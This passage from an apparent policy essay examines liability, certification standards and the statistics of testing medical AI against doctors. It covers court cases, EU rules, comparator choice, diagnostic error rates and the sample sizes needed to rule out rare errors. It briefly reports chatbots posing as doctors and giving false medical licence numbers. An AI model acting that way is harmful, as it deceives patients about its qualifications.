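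If the allegations about the tapering schedule are true, a court would have an unusually clear error to consider. Neurologists can testify about how quickly a patient may safely stop a particular drug, and the chat log should show what ChatGPT recommended. The parents would still have to prove that their daughter followed the schedule and that following it killed her.

The claim about licensing is a separate issue, because a government can stop someone from practising medicine without a licence even if the advice is good. In May 2026 the Pennsylvania Department of State asked a court to stop Character Technologies on this ground (*Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity*, 2026). Under the state's Medical Practice Act, the department doesn't have to show that anyone was injured. A month later, a reporter for the news organisation Spotlight PA tried ten other popular chatbots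 and found that five gave false Pennsylvania medical licence numbers when prompted (White, *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors*, 2026).

Such a case can be quick and can protect people before they are hurt, but winning it wouldn't show that a chatbot's advice fell below the standard of care. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a chiropractor who had no licence to practise medicine treated a patient who became paralysed. New York's highest court held that the missing licence was not evidence of negligence, so the patient still had to prove unskilful or careless treatment. The state's legislature later changed the rule so that injured patients no longer need separate evidence of carelessness to get to a jury, but they must still show that the treatment caused the injury.

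### What approval is worth in court

A company sued over a medical device often points out that the FDA let it sell the product. How much this helps depends mainly on which FDA review process the company used.

Premarket approval gives manufacturers strong protection from lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery during heart treatment, and he needed emergency surgery. His doctor had inflated it beyond the pressure stated on the label. Riegel and his wife sued the manufacturer, claiming among other things that the design and labelling were faulty. The US Supreme Court ruled against them because federal law bars states from imposing device safety requirements that differ from, or add to, the federal ones. The Court held that premarket approval creates federal requirements, and that a jury verdict under state law would add to them.

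Patients can still sue if the company broke the federal requirements and state law imposes a matching duty. If the blood-pressure system had premarket approval that required a check of every update, a patient harmed by an unchecked update might have a claim. A patient who argued that the approved design should have been safer would probably lose. The ruling also doesn't stop a patient from suing a doctor for malpractice.

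Clearance through the 510(k) route gives much less protection from lawsuits. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery after her pacemaker failed. The FDA had cleared the pacemaker as substantially equivalent to earlier devices, and the Supreme Court let her claims proceed. It reasoned that the agency had compared the pacemaker with older devices and had not required its particular design on safety grounds. The Court noted that FDA staff spent an average of 1,200 hours on a premarket approval and 20 on a 510(k) review.

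*Riegel* would therefore give little protection to an app like UpDoc, which the FDA cleared by comparing it with an earlier insulin-dosing system. The Supreme Court hasn't decided how much protection a De Novo authorisation like IDx-DR's gives. A manufacturer could argue that the rules the FDA wrote for this kind of device are specific enough to block some claims.

Compliance with a technical standard usually counts as evidence of care, not as a complete defence. Suppose the developer of the blood-pressure system followed IEC 62304, an international standard for developing medical software. The jury could treat this as a sign of good engineering and still find that a careful company would have tested for unreadable laboratory reports. The reasoning is similar to Learned Hand's in *The T.J. Hooper*, because an industry can set a standard too low. Some states give compliance more weight. Texas,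 for example, presumes that a manufacturer isn't liable if the product met a mandatory federal safety standard for the risk that caused the harm, though the claimant can rebut this by showing that the standard was inadequate.

Breaking a rule generally hurts a company more than following one helps it. In many states, violating a safety law meant to prevent the kind of accident that occurred can be enough to establish carelessness.

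### The European Union's new rules

The European Union will make some claims against developers easier. Its new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, expressly counts software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. The directive covers products that go on the market after that date, and rules from 1985 still apply to older ones.

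A claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. She doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Once her evidence makes the claim plausible, a judge can order the company to disclose relevant evidence.

The directive also tells judges when to presume that a product was defective:

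- The company fails to disclose the evidence that the court ordered.
- The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.
- An obvious malfunction during ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use caused the damage.

A judge must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that her allegation is likely to be true. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

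The patient with high potassium would have a stronger case under these rules than in most American courts. She could avoid the argument over whether software is a product, and a system that ignored a laboratory result in her record might count as an obvious malfunction. This is close to what Ramakrishnan wants American judges to do. The company couldn't avoid liability by showing that an update introduced the fault after the sale, because the directive holds manufacturers responsible for defects from updates under their control.

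Meeting mandatory safety rules helps a company argue that its product wasn't defective, but doesn't by itself defeat a claim. Countries may let a company avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. For an AI system, the parties could argue over whether this defence covers a rare error that the developer would have found only by testing millions of cases.

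The directive doesn't settle whether a single wrong answer makes a system defective. If a system harms one patient in 100,000 and doctors harm three in 100,000, its maker could argue that it is as safe as anyone is entitled to expect. A patient harmed by the system could reply that she was entitled to expect it to read her blood test correctly. The answer will depend partly on what the court compares the system with.

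The directive also excludes purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help a client whose AI system missed a court deadline. Claims that a doctor or hospital was careless stay under national law. The European Commission proposed a second directive to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Slow cases and unnoticed injuries

Malpractice claims are slow and expensive to resolve. Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2006), in *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation*, reviewed 1,452 closed claims from five American insurers. The average claim closed five years after the injury. For every dollar paid to patients, another 54 cents went to lawyers, experts and other administrative costs. An AI company might replace its model several times before a jury reached a verdict on the first version.

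The delay matters less than it seems if the lesson of a verdict applies to later versions. If a court held a developer liable for ignoring unreadable laboratory reports, other developers would learn to check for them, whatever model they used. Companies also change their products when someone sues, and insurers may raise premiums before any trial. According to Medical Brief, Michelle Mello, who teaches law at Stanford and helped write the 2006 study, said that courts are well equipped to resolve legal issues over AI.

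Costs are a more serious obstacle for people with small injuries. American lawyers usually take these cases for a share of the damages, and few would spend $100,000 on experts to recover $30,000. Patients can sometimes combine their claims, but judges often refuse to allow this when their medical histories differ.

Cohen warns that patients may also struggle to prove that an AI system caused a poor outcome. Software can provide better evidence than a human doctor about what led to a decision, because nobody can rerun the doctor's decision. If the developer has kept the software version and its inputs, an expert can add the missing potassium result to the record and run the request again. If the system then refuses the renewal in 98 of 100 attempts, the missing result almost certainly explains why it approved the original request. But even a perfect record of the software can't show whether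 a frail patient's heart would have stopped even if the system had refused the renewal.

Liability also weakens when a company can't pay. If one fault injured 500 patients and each claim was worth $2 million, the total would be $1 billion. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer facing ruin might take greater risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. Compulsory insurance would help, but only up to the policy's limit.

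Courts are least useful when nobody notices the harm. If an older patient with heart disease dies at home, her family may not suspect that a renewed prescription killed her. The Harvard Medical Practice Study, which examined the records of patients treated in New York hospitals in 1984, found that fewer than 2 per cent of negligent injuries led to a malpractice claim. At that rate, if the developer of the blood-pressure system negligently injured 50 patients in a year, it could expect about one claim, and its managers might well conclude that the system was safe.

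## Which practitioner the system should be compared with

Whether 50 negligent injuries a year is a bad record depends on how many such injuries doctors would have caused while treating the same patients. That number depends on which doctors are chosen for the comparison, and this choice alone can decide the result.

Suppose an AI system examines photographs of moles and decides who needs a biopsy. Of every 1,000 patients, 50 have melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and the system wrongly reassures six of them, an error rate of 0.6 per cent of all patients. These figures and the others in the table are hypothetical. The doctors and AI systems in the table all order the same number of needless biopsies, because otherwise a system could miss fewer cancers simply by referring more people.

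| Comparator | Patients with a missed melanoma | Does the system do at least as well? |
|---|---|---|
| No care at all | 5.0% | Yes |
| Minimally competent primary-care doctor | 2.0% | Yes |
| Average primary-care doctor | 1.0% | Yes |
| Average primary-care doctor using AI | 0.7% | Yes |
| Dermatologist | 0.5% | No |
| Typical rival AI system | 0.4% | No |

The minimally competent doctor is closest to the legal standard, since a doctor can be worse than average without being negligent. But a low legal minimum is tolerable because most doctors exceed it. If a system that missed melanoma in 2.0 per cent of patients replaced every primary-care doctor in a state, it would double the number of missed cancers. Average performance is also easier to measure, because a certifier can recruit a random sample of doctors but has no list of those who are only just competent.

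Courts generally hold specialists to the standard of their specialty, so a company that advertises a digital dermatologist should expect its system to be compared with dermatologists. That standard would be too strict for a system offered in place of a primary-care visit. But a primary-care doctor who is unsure about a mole refers the patient to a dermatologist, so the fair comparison is with the whole process, including referrals.

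As doctors adopt AI, the realistic alternative to an autonomous system becomes a doctor who uses one. That comparator may be easier to beat than it sounds. A comment in Nature Medicine, *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), lists eight studies that compared AI with physicians. Three of them also tested physicians who could use the AI, and in each the AI alone scored higher than those physicians. The gap was large in one study (92 per cent against 76) and negligible in another (43.7 against 43.0). The three studies used written cases and older models, so they don't settle whether AI does better alone. Ezekiel Emanuel and the investor Vinod Khosla have argued in JAMA that AI alone may soon provide better care than either doctors or doctors working with AI. Ranji replies in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"* that medicine's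 long experience with quality improvement is a reason for caution.

Comparing a system with its rivals helps a hospital choose a product, but doesn't show that the product meets a professional standard, because the rivals might all be bad. Comparing it with the care patients would otherwise get has the same weakness when they would get no care, since even the worst system in the NOHARM test did better than giving no advice. The mole system would find 44 of the 50 melanomas, which is a good reason to let people without a doctor use it but doesn't show that it meets a professional standard.

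### The reasonable computer

In *The Reasonable Computer*, the law professor Ryan Abbott (2018) sets out two stages. In the first, if a supplier shows that its autonomous machine is safer than a reasonable person, courts would judge the machine's act as they would a person's, and the supplier would pay only if the act was careless. Abbott thinks suppliers would otherwise probably have to pay regardless of fault, which would discourage them from selling machines that prevent accidents. In the second stage, courts would eventually compare people with machines.

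In the second stage, machines are safer than people and practical to use, and courts judge people by what a machine would have done. In Abbott's example, a driver travelling at 40 miles an hour hits a child 150 feet ahead. If the same car under automated control would have stopped in about 100 feet, the driver is liable, even if no human could have reacted in time. Similarly, a dermatologist could be liable for missing a melanoma that available software would have caught, even if all her colleagues would have missed it.

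This seems harsh, but Abbott points out that the law already holds some people liable even when they do their best. A driver with slow reflexes can't escape liability by showing that she reacted as fast as she could. He would make exceptions where no suitable machine existed, where the defendant couldn't get or afford one, or where there was an overriding reason to use a person, such as a regulation requiring one.

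Abbott considers and rejects a milder rule, under which a reasonable person is someone who uses the machine. Suppose a self-driving car is ten times safer than a human driver overall but half as safe on icy roads. If a careful driver skids on black ice and crashes, she could be at fault under the milder rule for not using the self-driving car, even though that car would have been more likely to crash there. Abbott would instead ask what the self-driving car would have done on that patch of ice.

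A certifier could apply Abbott's approach more easily than a jury can imagine what a reasonable person would have done, because the certifier can run a fixed version of a program on the disputed case again. Someone still has to decide which program to use, and Abbott mentions the customary, the average and the safest technology as possibilities without choosing among them. In the mole example, the typical rival program misses melanoma in 0.4 per cent of patients, and the best might miss it in 0.1 per cent.

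### A standard that combines people and machines

Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, argues that comparing AI only with people sets too low a standard, and that many fields have too few AI systems to compare with one another. He would instead compare an algorithm with all the people and AI systems doing the same task, and treat it as negligent if it caused injury more often than they did as a group.

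Each group counts in proportion to the cases it handles. Suppose that doctors make an error in 1.0 per cent of cases and typical AI systems in 0.4 per cent and, for simplicity, that every error causes an injury.

| Share of cases handled by AI | Calculation | Highest acceptable error rate |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.4 | 0.94% |
| Nine tenths | 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.9 × 0.4 | 0.46% |

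The mole system, at 0.6 per cent, passes at first but fails once AI handles more than two thirds of cases, although it is no worse than before.

Diamantis expects this rule to encourage companies to release every algorithm that makes people safer overall, and no others. That is only roughly right, because the effect on safety depends on what the new system replaces. When AI handles nine tenths of cases, the mole system fails, even though it would make patients safer at a clinic that could otherwise offer only an average doctor. When AI handles one tenth, a system with an error rate of 0.9 per cent passes, even at a clinic that would otherwise have used a system with a rate of 0.4 per cent.

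A moving standard can be fair. The care that the law expects of doctors also changes as medicine improves, and a software company can update every copy of its product, whereas a profession has to retrain its members one by one. But under this rule the limit can tighten because more patients use AI, even without a new discovery or a better product. A company can't control that, and may not be able to predict it.

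The certifier could still update the limit as AI's share of cases grows. If that share rose from 60 to 70 per cent during a year, the limit would fall from 0.64 to 0.58 per cent, and the mole system would pass in January and fail in December. The certifier could publish a limit each January and let certificates run for the year. By December, the system would make two more errors per 10,000 patients than the current average, which seems acceptable in exchange for a rule that companies can plan around.

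The rule is less attractive as a complete defence in court. In Corporate Crime Reporter's interview *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI*, Diamantis accepted that a company whose self-driving cars beat the baseline would owe nothing even if one malfunctioned and killed someone. The complete defence in the first version of California's SB 813 had the same drawback.

The rule also needs good data on everyone who does the task. Diamantis's example is accidents per mile driven, and he says states collect much of that data. Nobody keeps a comparable count of missed melanomas.

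### How often doctors get the diagnosis wrong

Published estimates of diagnostic error vary widely. *Factors and impact of physicians' diagnostic errors in malpractice claims in Japan* cites a study that put the rate among American outpatients at 5.08 per cent, or about 12 million adults a year. *Framing diagnostic error* cites an estimate that 5.7 per cent of visits to American emergency departments involve a diagnostic error and that 0.3 per cent of patients suffer serious preventable harm as a result. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* reports errors in 52 of 347 patients, or 15 per cent. The errors harmed 43 of the 52, five of them seriously.

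Some of this variation comes from differences in the work. Radiologists and pathologists, who diagnose from images, make errors in 2 to 5 per cent of cases, while the rate in other clinical fields can reach 15 per cent, according to *Identification of factors associated with diagnostic error in primary care*. But much depends on whether researchers count errors or harm. For primary care, *Missed diagnostic opportunities and English general practice* cites an error rate that may be as high as 15 per cent and a rate of harm of only 0.1 per cent. A system that made errors in 2 per cent of cases would seem much better than practitioners if compared with their error rate, but much worse if compared with their rate of harm.

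The illness matters even more, because doctors miss 2.2 per cent of heart attacks but 62.1 per cent of spinal abscesses, according to *Challenges and Solutions in Applying Large Language Models to Guideline-Based Management Planning*. Suppose an AI system missed 10 per cent of each. Among 1,000 patients with heart attacks and ten with spinal abscesses, doctors would miss about 28 cases and the system 101. The system would be far better than doctors at finding abscesses but far too dangerous to use on people with chest pain. A certifier therefore needs to compare the system with doctors separately for each dangerous illness, or at least compare them on the same mixture of illnesses.

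Even "error" is hard to define. *Diagnostic Discrepancies Between Emergency Department Assessment and Internal Medicine Discharge Diagnosis* explains that researchers at a Swiss hospital counted differences between patients' first and final diagnoses because they could measure those more directly than errors. A difference may be nobody's fault, since an illness can develop after the first examination. An error may not be negligent either, as when a cervical smear is ambiguous. None of these figures is therefore a breach rate, the baseline a certifier most needs.

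### Giving doctors and AI the same cases

A certifier can avoid some of these problems by testing doctors and the system on the same patients. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, did this with 79 randomly chosen patients admitted through a Boston hospital's emergency room. They gave text from each patient's record to two experienced internists and to o1, an OpenAI model released that year. The internists and o1 each suggested up to five diagnoses at each of three points in the patient's care. Two other internists graded the lists without being told who had written them, and usually couldn't tell.

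| Point in the patient's care | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage by a nurse | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| Assessment by an emergency doctor | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

The figures are the shares of cases in which the list included the right diagnosis or one very close to it. At triage, o1 succeeded in nine more cases than the first doctor. At admission, it led the first doctor by only three cases, while the first doctor led the second by six. Testing just one doctor would therefore have been a poor way to estimate how good doctors are.

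The study appeared in Science in April 2026 with 76 of these cases and a similar result at triage. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reported that the model matched and often outperformed doctors. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a physician who writes as allenlimd notes that the lead at admission was not statistically significant. He also objects that five of the six experiments relied on physicians whom other researchers had scored earlier, on different cases and with different graders. The objection about graders is sound, because a more generous grader could account for part of a gap. The objection about cases seems mistaken, because the 2024 version describes giving the model the same cases the earlier physicians had seen.

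In one of those experiments, the result depended more on which outcome was measured than on which doctors the model was compared with. The model got a perfect score for explaining its reasoning in 78 of 80 answers, compared with 28 of 80 for fully trained doctors and 16 of 80 for doctors still in training. But it was not significantly better than either group at listing the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, which matter most for a standard of care.

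The emergency test was fair in that everyone read the same text but, as Narang (2026) points out, doctors normally also see and hear the patient. In three other studies on the Nature Medicine list, doctors questioned actors through a text chat, which the doctors weren't used to. In one of these, the doctors' first diagnosis was right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for the AI.

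Guidance from outside medicine is to test people and AI under closely matched conditions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people the same instructions, response format and tools as the AI. It proposes testing a cross-section of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which suits a study of general intelligence but not a test of doctors. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, asks researchers to state how much time and which resources people had, and warns that a badly run test can underestimate people as well as models. The time allowed can by itself change who performs better. In *PaperBench* (2025), an AI agent initially did better than human researchers at reproducing machine-learning papers, but the humans overtook it after 24 hours.

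In a certification test, doctors should work under the conditions of the service the system would replace, which often differ from the system's own. If the mole system replaces a visit to a clinic, the doctors should be able to touch the mole and ask how long it has been there, since patients would lose those advantages. If it replaces a service in which doctors judge photographs sent by phone, the doctors should get only the photographs.

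Expert disagreement limits how precise any such comparison can be. In the experiments by Brodeur and colleagues, kappa between pairs of graders ranged from 0.28 to 0.89. The 0.28 is misleading, because those graders agreed on 86 per cent of cases. Kappa was low because nearly all the answers were good, so the graders would often have agreed by chance. But kappa was only 0.42 for a set of six diagnostic cases. A certifier shouldn't make much of a small difference in scores when the graders disagree that often.

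A certifier could use disagreement among experts instead of forcing them to agree. SCT-Bench, one of the tests described in *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, tests how well a system judges whether new information makes a diagnosis more or less likely, scoring each answer against the spread of answers from an expert panel. Under a common scoring rule for such tests, if six of ten experts chose "more likely" and three chose "much more likely", the first answer would earn full credit and the second would earn half. This is closer to the law's tolerance of respectable minorities than requiring a single right answer, although the law wouldn't treat a doctor who followed such a minority as having only partly met the standard.

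### What a study could settle

None of this research can establish what error rate is "reasonable". Jurors hear about one patient and decide whether the defendant was careless, without saying how many similar mistakes in 1,000 they would accept. Collecting thousands of verdicts wouldn't reveal a rate either, because most injured patients never sue. The acceptable risk also depends on what it would take to avoid it. A risk of 1 in 25,000 was too high in Barbara Helling's case because a pressure test was cheap and harmless, whereas patients die far more often in some operations without any negligence. A statute that requires a system to match a "reasonably prudent" provider, as the Cicero Institute's act does, leaves whoever applies it to choose the acceptable rate.

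A certifier could replace the invented figures in the mole table with real ones. It would draw patients at random from those the system is meant to serve, use biopsies or later follow-up to establish who had melanoma, and compare the system with random samples of primary-care doctors, dermatologists and doctors using AI. Appointment records would show how many patients would have waited months or seen nobody without the system. Independent experts would also review each missed melanoma, without knowing who had missed it, to estimate the breach rate.

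The study still wouldn't show which row of the table should be the pass mark. Requiring the system to match dermatologists would protect patients who can see one, but take the system away from those who can't. Requiring only that it be better than no care would help patients without a dermatologist now, but could give a state an excuse not to send them a doctor. A legislature or medical board should decide who bears which risks, rather than a certifier, whose clients have an interest in an easy comparator.

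A sensible default would be to compare the system with the average practitioner the patient would normally see, working with their usual tools and referrals. This standard is stricter than the legal minimum, but a system that may replace thousands of doctors should not make care worse overall. The mole system could replace a primary-care visit under this standard, but not a dermatologist's examination. In a town with no doctor, a regulator could still allow a system that failed the test, with a certificate stating that it had only been shown to be better than no care.

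## How many cases it takes to show that serious errors are rare

A certifier who compares a system with ordinary doctors has to observe both until there are enough mistakes to count. Serious mistakes are rare, so a small test of a dangerous system will often contain none. A system that makes a serious error in one case in 100 has a 37 per cent chance of making none in 100 cases.

### The rule of three

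Suppose a system has the same probability p of making a serious error in every case, and an error in one case doesn't make an error in another more likely. The chance that it makes no serious errors in n cases is (1 − p)^n. A certifier who wants 95 per cent confidence looks for the error rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. A higher error rate would make the clean run even less likely, so the certifier can treat 3/n as an upper limit. This rule works well for more than about 30 cases. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read that an operation had caused no complications.

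If the system makes one error, the certifier has to add the probability of exactly one error to the left side of the equation. The limit then rises to about 4.7/n, and two errors raise it to about 6.3/n.

| Cases tested | Upper limit with no serious errors | With one | With two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 6.2% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 0.38% | 0.50% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% | 0.21% |
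| 30,000 | 0.010% | 0.016% | 0.021% |

Showing that the blood-pressure system meets its limit of 1 dangerous renewal in 1,000 therefore requires about 3,000 cases without an error. If the last of them turned out to be an error, the certifier would need about 1,700 more cases without one. The imagined certificate that reported failures on three of 2,000 requests would support a limit of only about 1 in 260.

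### What Utah's stages can show

Nolla's acne pilot has two steps, after 100 and 500 patients. If there are no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent at the first step and 0.6 per cent at the second. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 patients with no serious errors.

ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) reports that, by Nolla's account, moving on from each step requires 95 per cent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state, as well as the required number of patients. These safeguards are useful, but a system that agrees with physicians in 95 of the first 100 cases could still have a true agreement rate of only 90 per cent.

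Doctronic's prescription renewals carry more risk. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), physicians review renewals for the first 250 patients before they are issued and for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. If they found no serious errors among all 1,250 patients, the true rate could still be about 1 in 400. Press reports describe 250 reviews for each class of drug, which would provide much stronger evidence.

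The pilot is still some way from that. It received 2,317 refill requests between January and September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). The company reports no adverse events. If only the requests the AI completed should count, the upper limit is at least 0.5 per cent, and dividing by all 2,317 would wrongly give 0.13 per cent.

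### Showing that a system is no worse than doctors

The rule of three can mislead people who use it to compare two options. Suppose a system makes no serious errors in 100 cases and doctors make two. Someone who compares the system's upper limit under the rule (3 per cent) with the doctors' observed rate (2 per cent) will conclude that the system is worse. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against mixing methods in this way. The upper limit for the doctors would be 6.2 per cent.

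A non-inferiority test compares the two directly. The certifier fixes a margin in advance, measures both error rates, and passes the system if the upper confidence limit on the difference is below the margin. If the system and the doctors really have the same error rate p, the number of cases needed in each group is about

n = (a + b)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

where d is the margin. The value of a depends on how often the certifier is willing to pass a system that is worse by the full margin, and is 1.645 for a one-sided 5 per cent risk. The value of b depends on the power, which is the chance that a system as good as the doctors will pass, and is 0.842 for 80 per cent.

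For a serious-error rate of 2 per cent and a margin of half a percentage point, the first part of the formula is 2.487², or about 6.19, and the second is 2 × 0.02 × 0.98, or 0.0392. Multiplying them and dividing by 0.005² gives about 9,700 cases in each group. If the doctors made 194 serious errors in their 9,700 cases, the system could make up to 209 and pass. One in five systems just as good as the doctors would fail by chance. Reducing that to one in ten would take about 13,400 cases per group.

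The certifier can give the same 9,700 cases to the doctors and the system, and would need somewhat fewer if both tended to fail on the same patients. It would also need far fewer cases to pass a system that is better than the doctors. If the system's true error rate were 1.5 per cent, about 2,100 cases per group would be enough.

### Choosing the margin

The number of cases needed depends heavily on the margin. Doubling the margin to one percentage point would cut the number to about 2,400 per group, and halving it to a quarter of a point would raise the number to nearly 39,000. A developer will therefore prefer a wide margin even if its system is good.

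But the formula doesn't determine how wide the margin should be. A system that was worse by the full half point would make 1,000 extra serious errors in 200,000 cases. Some patients might accept that risk for a renewal that costs $4 and takes a minute, especially if they have no car or no doctor nearby. Patients who can easily see a doctor would gain very little by taking the same risk. Weighing one group's interests against the other's is a value judgment, so it belongs to a legislature or medical board, as does the choice of comparator.

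A margin of half a percentage point can be far too large for a rare error. If doctors issue a dangerous renewal in 1 case in 2,000, that margin would allow a system to issue 11 times as many. Small concessions can also accumulate if certifiers compare each new system with the last one they approved. Four successive systems, each worse by half a point, would raise the error rate from 2 to 4 per cent. The FDA's 510(k) process has a similar weakness because it lets manufacturers compare new devices with ones already cleared. Certifiers should therefore compare each new system with doctors.

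### Why the real number is usually larger

Doctronic's list has 191 drugs, so 1,250 patients spread evenly would be six or seven per drug. Seven clean cases leave open an error rate of up to 35 per cent. The list includes vitamin C and the blood thinner apixaban, and hundreds of safe vitamin renewals would be very little evidence about apixaban. Showing that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000 for every drug would take 573,000 clean cases. A certifier could reasonably group drugs with similar dangers, but it would then be assuming that the system handles them equally well.

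Similar cases also provide less information than the same number of independent cases. Suppose a test has 3,000 renewals from 300 patients, ten each, and the correlation between errors on the same patient's renewals is 0.5. A standard correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5, or 5.5, so the test is equivalent to about 545 independent cases. The upper limit on the error rate is then about 1 in 180 instead of 1 in 1,000. This is likely to matter in Utah, because Doctronic's co-founder said in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that many patients come back almost immediately to renew a second or third drug.

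Reviewers miss errors too. If they notice only 80 per cent of the serious ones, the certifier has to divide the upper limit on the error rate by 0.8, and needs 37,500 cases in which reviewers find no serious error, instead of 30,000, to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000.

Doctronic's early results show how imprecise reviewers can be. Over the first five months, the physician who reviewed the AI's recommended renewals agreed with 91 per cent of them. When that physician wanted more information, a second one looked at the case, and at least one of the two approved the renewal 97 per cent of the time. The second figure is less reassuring than it looks because the second physician saw only cases the first had questioned, and so could add approvals but couldn't catch a renewal that the first had wrongly approved. Most of the disagreements were probably harmless, but when doctors disagree about 9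 cases in 100, their agreement rate can't establish that dangerous errors occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000.

Harm can also take months to appear. The American College of Physicians told Utah's medical licensing board that a refill request may be a chance to notice a worsening condition. When a system renews a drug and nobody notices that the patient's kidneys are failing, the renewal will look fine for some time. If only a quarter of serious harms appear within three months, a trial that found none among 3,000 patients by then could not rule out a serious harm rate as high as 1 in 250. The rate could be even higher if the trial's reviewers also missed some harms.

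### Ways to need fewer cases

Counting minor errors as well as serious ones gives a certifier more data from the same number of cases. Estimating any error rate to within 20 per cent takes about 96 errors. If minor errors occur in 1 case in 100 and serious ones in 1 in 10,000, that means 9,600 cases for the minor errors and 960,000 for the serious ones. Doctronic already grades its disagreements with clinicians by severity, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* states that none of those reported in roughly the first three months rated above "minor-to-moderate risk". A certifier could combine the grades in a weighted score, but someone would have to choose the weights. The certifier would also have to assume that a system with few minor errors has few serious ones, which would be false of a system that gets doses right but fails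 to account for pregnancy.

Using deliberately difficult cases can reduce the number needed even further. Suppose that 1 renewal request in 100 contains a hidden danger, such as a recent high potassium result, and that the system never issues a dangerous renewal for the other 99. To show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 of all renewals are dangerous, the certifier then needs to show only that the system fails on fewer than 1 in 100 of the difficult requests, which takes 300 clean cases instead of 30,000. However, the result depends on the certifier's list of dangers. If hidden dangers were three times as common as assumed, the upper limit on dangerous renewals would be three times as high, and the test would not include any danger that nobody had thought of.

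A certifier can also count earlier evidence. If a previous version handled 2,000 similar requests without a serious error, the certifier might count each as half a new case and so need only 2,000 new clean cases to support a limit of 1 in 1,000. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* defends using such information openly, arguing that it is "better to be candid than conservative" and that cautious limits can lead to bad decisions when used in later calculations. That is right in principle, but how much weight to give earlier cases is a judgment, and a developer will usually argue for more. An independent body should set the weight before anyone sees the new results.

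Finally, a certifier can examine the results as they arrive and stop early, provided it uses a stopping rule that accounts for the repeated looks. If it instead repeated an ordinary test after every hundred cases and stopped at the first pass, each extra look would give a bad system another chance to pass by luck.

One such rule compares a good system, which issues a dangerous renewal in 1 case in 5,000, with one at the limit of 1 in 1,000. After each case, the certifier divides the probability of the results so far at the good system's error rate by their probability at the limit. A clean case raises this ratio by about 0.08 per cent, while an error cuts it to a fifth of its previous value. The system passes if the ratio reaches 20 and fails if it falls to 0.2. A system at the limit has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever passing, however often the certifier checks the results.

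Under this rule, a system passes after about 3,740 cases without an error, and each error raises that number by about 2,010. A system fails if it makes a second error within the first 2,010 cases, and about 60 per cent of systems whose error rate is at the limit would fail by that point. A fixed-size test with similar protection would need about 6,300 cases and allow two errors.

The saving isn't guaranteed, since a system that made two errors at unlucky moments could need 7,760 cases. An early stop also leaves less information about individual drugs, and harm that takes a year to appear would come too late to stop a three-month trial. The certifier has to write the rule before the first case and start again if the company changes the system. Doctronic's other co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals where it had been too cautious.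 That might help patients, but the cases before the change would be evidence about a different version.

### The driving comparison

The best-known attempt to show that a machine rarely makes fatal mistakes involves driverless cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far the cars would have to travel to show this. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

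The fleet would need to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take roughly 500 years, to show with 95 per cent confidence and 80 per cent power that the cars were 20 per cent safer than people. Showing a 5 per cent improvement would take 215 billion miles. Even these figures were calculated as if the human death rate were known and fixed, although it had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by the time of the study. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving alone before release, and called for pilot studies and rules that change as evidence arrives.

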